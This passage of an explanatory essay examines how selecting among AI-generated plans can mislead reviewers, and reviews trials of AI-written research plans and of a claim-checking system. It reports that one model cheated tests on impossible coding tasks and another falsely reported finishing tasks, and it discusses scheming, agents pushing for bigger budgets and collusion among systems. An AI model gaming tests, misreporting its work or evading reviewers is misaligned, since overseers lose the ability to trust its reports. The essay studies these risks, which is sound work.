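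*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the design of data transformations for training image classifiers. It compares a brute-force search, which scored thousands of candidates after one pass through the training data, with methods in which language models proposed between 10 and 270 candidates. In one case, the quick score had almost no correlation with accuracy after 20 passes, and the brute-force search had the highest average quick score of the five methods but the lowest final accuracy. In another case, the correlation was 0.76, and the brute-force search ranked in the middle on both measures. These results fit the idea that more searching does the most harm when the score is a poor guide, though the study lacked a control to rule out a competing explanation.

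The analogy fails most clearly when the planner can predict what its reviewers will approve. A planner trained on thousands of past approvals and rejections may have learned which plans people like. It could then write a single plan that suits reviewers as well as the best of thousands would have. Because the selection took place during training, the log would contain only one candidate, and reviewers would see no reason to discount it.

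### Is selection different from deception?

Like a questionable research practice, selection can mislead people without an accident or a lie. The managers have practical reasons to treat it as a third category, separate from error and deception. Checking each figure more carefully helps against a fallible planner, but not when every figure in the plan came from a sound method. If the planner is deceptive, rejecting all its plans may be safest. But the best of 100 plans may really be the best available. In the example it was $1.8 million better than average, and managers who rejected it as a trap would lose that money. If selection is the only problem, they can count the plans, discount the estimate accordingly and get a fresh estimate.

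Others think that reviewers must guard against strong selection as they would against an adversary. Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that even when an AI system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective), training it on human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that agents built from the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten reports that agree may be little better evidence than one. If they are right, the average miss rate of 5 percent is the wrong figure to use, because training has steered the planner towards the flaws that reviewers miss.

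Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests of current models on especially hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29 percent of runs that it had finished a task. These cases are closer to fabrication than to selection. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, and they worry more about errors that look right.

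A commenter on Drexler's post applied the same reasoning to whole organisations of AI systems, writing that even if every agent is mostly well behaved, there is still pressure in the wrong direction, for example towards asking for a larger budget. Other critics object that a planner good enough to be useful could be a dangerous agent, even if people carefully separate it from the systems that carry out its plans. Drexler answers that it would be hard for separate systems to collude.

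Both sides can agree that selection and deception produce similar plans when the search is thorough enough. But a plan selected for passing one reviewer has no special advantage with a second reviewer who has different blind spots and played no part in the selection, whereas a deceiver would expect the second reviewer and prepare for her. If her verdicts go back to the planner, through training or repeated resubmission, it will adapt to her as well, without intending to. Selection is therefore worth treating as a separate problem as long as reviewers can keep the results of at least one good check from the planner. If they can't, it is safer to assume an adversary.

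### Trials on AI-written plans and claims

The closest thing to a controlled trial of AI-written plans compared them with human ones but didn't test any of the remedies. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had a human specialist and three AI models each write one-page plans for the same eight research projects. Four physicists and two newer AI models then scored the 32 anonymous plans from 1 to 5, using criteria the researchers had set beforehand.

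| Who wrote the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human specialist | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers rated the AI plans about as highly as the human ones, while the AI reviewers rated them almost a point higher. ChatGPT's plans got the highest average from both AI reviewers and the lowest from the human reviewers. With only eight projects, that reversal could be due to chance. But if it is real, a system that used AI critics to choose among plans, as Drexler suggests, could choose the plans people rate lowest.

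The AI plans in this study came from a single attempt, so the finding that they matched human plans applies to unselected plans. The human reviewers, who also co-wrote the study, often disagreed with each other. The models that wrote the plans date from mid-2025. The AI plans were weakest on feasibility and timelines, which are hard to check on paper.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a smaller gap of the same kind. It compared 36 research proposals that people wrote with AI help and 34 that they wrote with another person. GPT-4.1 gave 42 percent of the AI-assisted proposals an average score of at least 4, compared with 24 percent of the others. A human panel gave about 17 percent of each group a score that high.

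Wei and colleagues have tried several of the remedies above on claims about data. In their system, a language model turns a question into an analysis plan, and the software locks the plan before any results exist. Ordinary code then reaches a verdict, without the language model, by applying five checks. These cover the number of tests run, known differences between hospitals or scanners, statistical power, agreement among at least 60 percent of alternative analyses, and replication in separate data.

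The researchers tested the system on 150 claims with a deliberate flaw, such as a comparison of patients and healthy people who were mostly scanned at different sites. Four other methods, including a language model judge and a simple rule based on statistical significance, accepted 23 to 38 percent of the flawed claims. The system accepted at most 3 percent, and none at its strictest setting. When the researchers let a model propose 10,716 revised analyses of flawed claims, none passed.

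These figures are weaker evidence about selection than they seem. The researchers designed each flaw to break one of the rules that the system enforces, which gave the system an advantage. Most of the other methods' mistakes were on comparisons across different sites, of which they accepted 79 to 100 percent. Removing the check for site differences raised the share of flawed claims accepted at the strictest setting by 24 percentage points. Much of the improvement therefore came from a check on the quality of the analysis, not from counting tests or fixing criteria in advance.

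The system and the language model judge performed more similarly on published findings, a test that was harder to design for. At its strictest setting, the system accepted 41 percent of the 51 findings that the literature supports, the same share as the judge. It accepted two of the 19 unsupported findings, while the judge accepted four. Language models and experts who reviewed the literature assigned the labels, but that literature may itself favour positive results.

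None of these trials applied the remedies to a plan of action like the hospital's, in which people have to act on a forecast they can't check against existing data. Hu and Tang tested fresh evaluation on instructions for language models, and Wei and colleagues tested fixed criteria on statistical claims. For plans of action, the case for the remedies is an argument by analogy.
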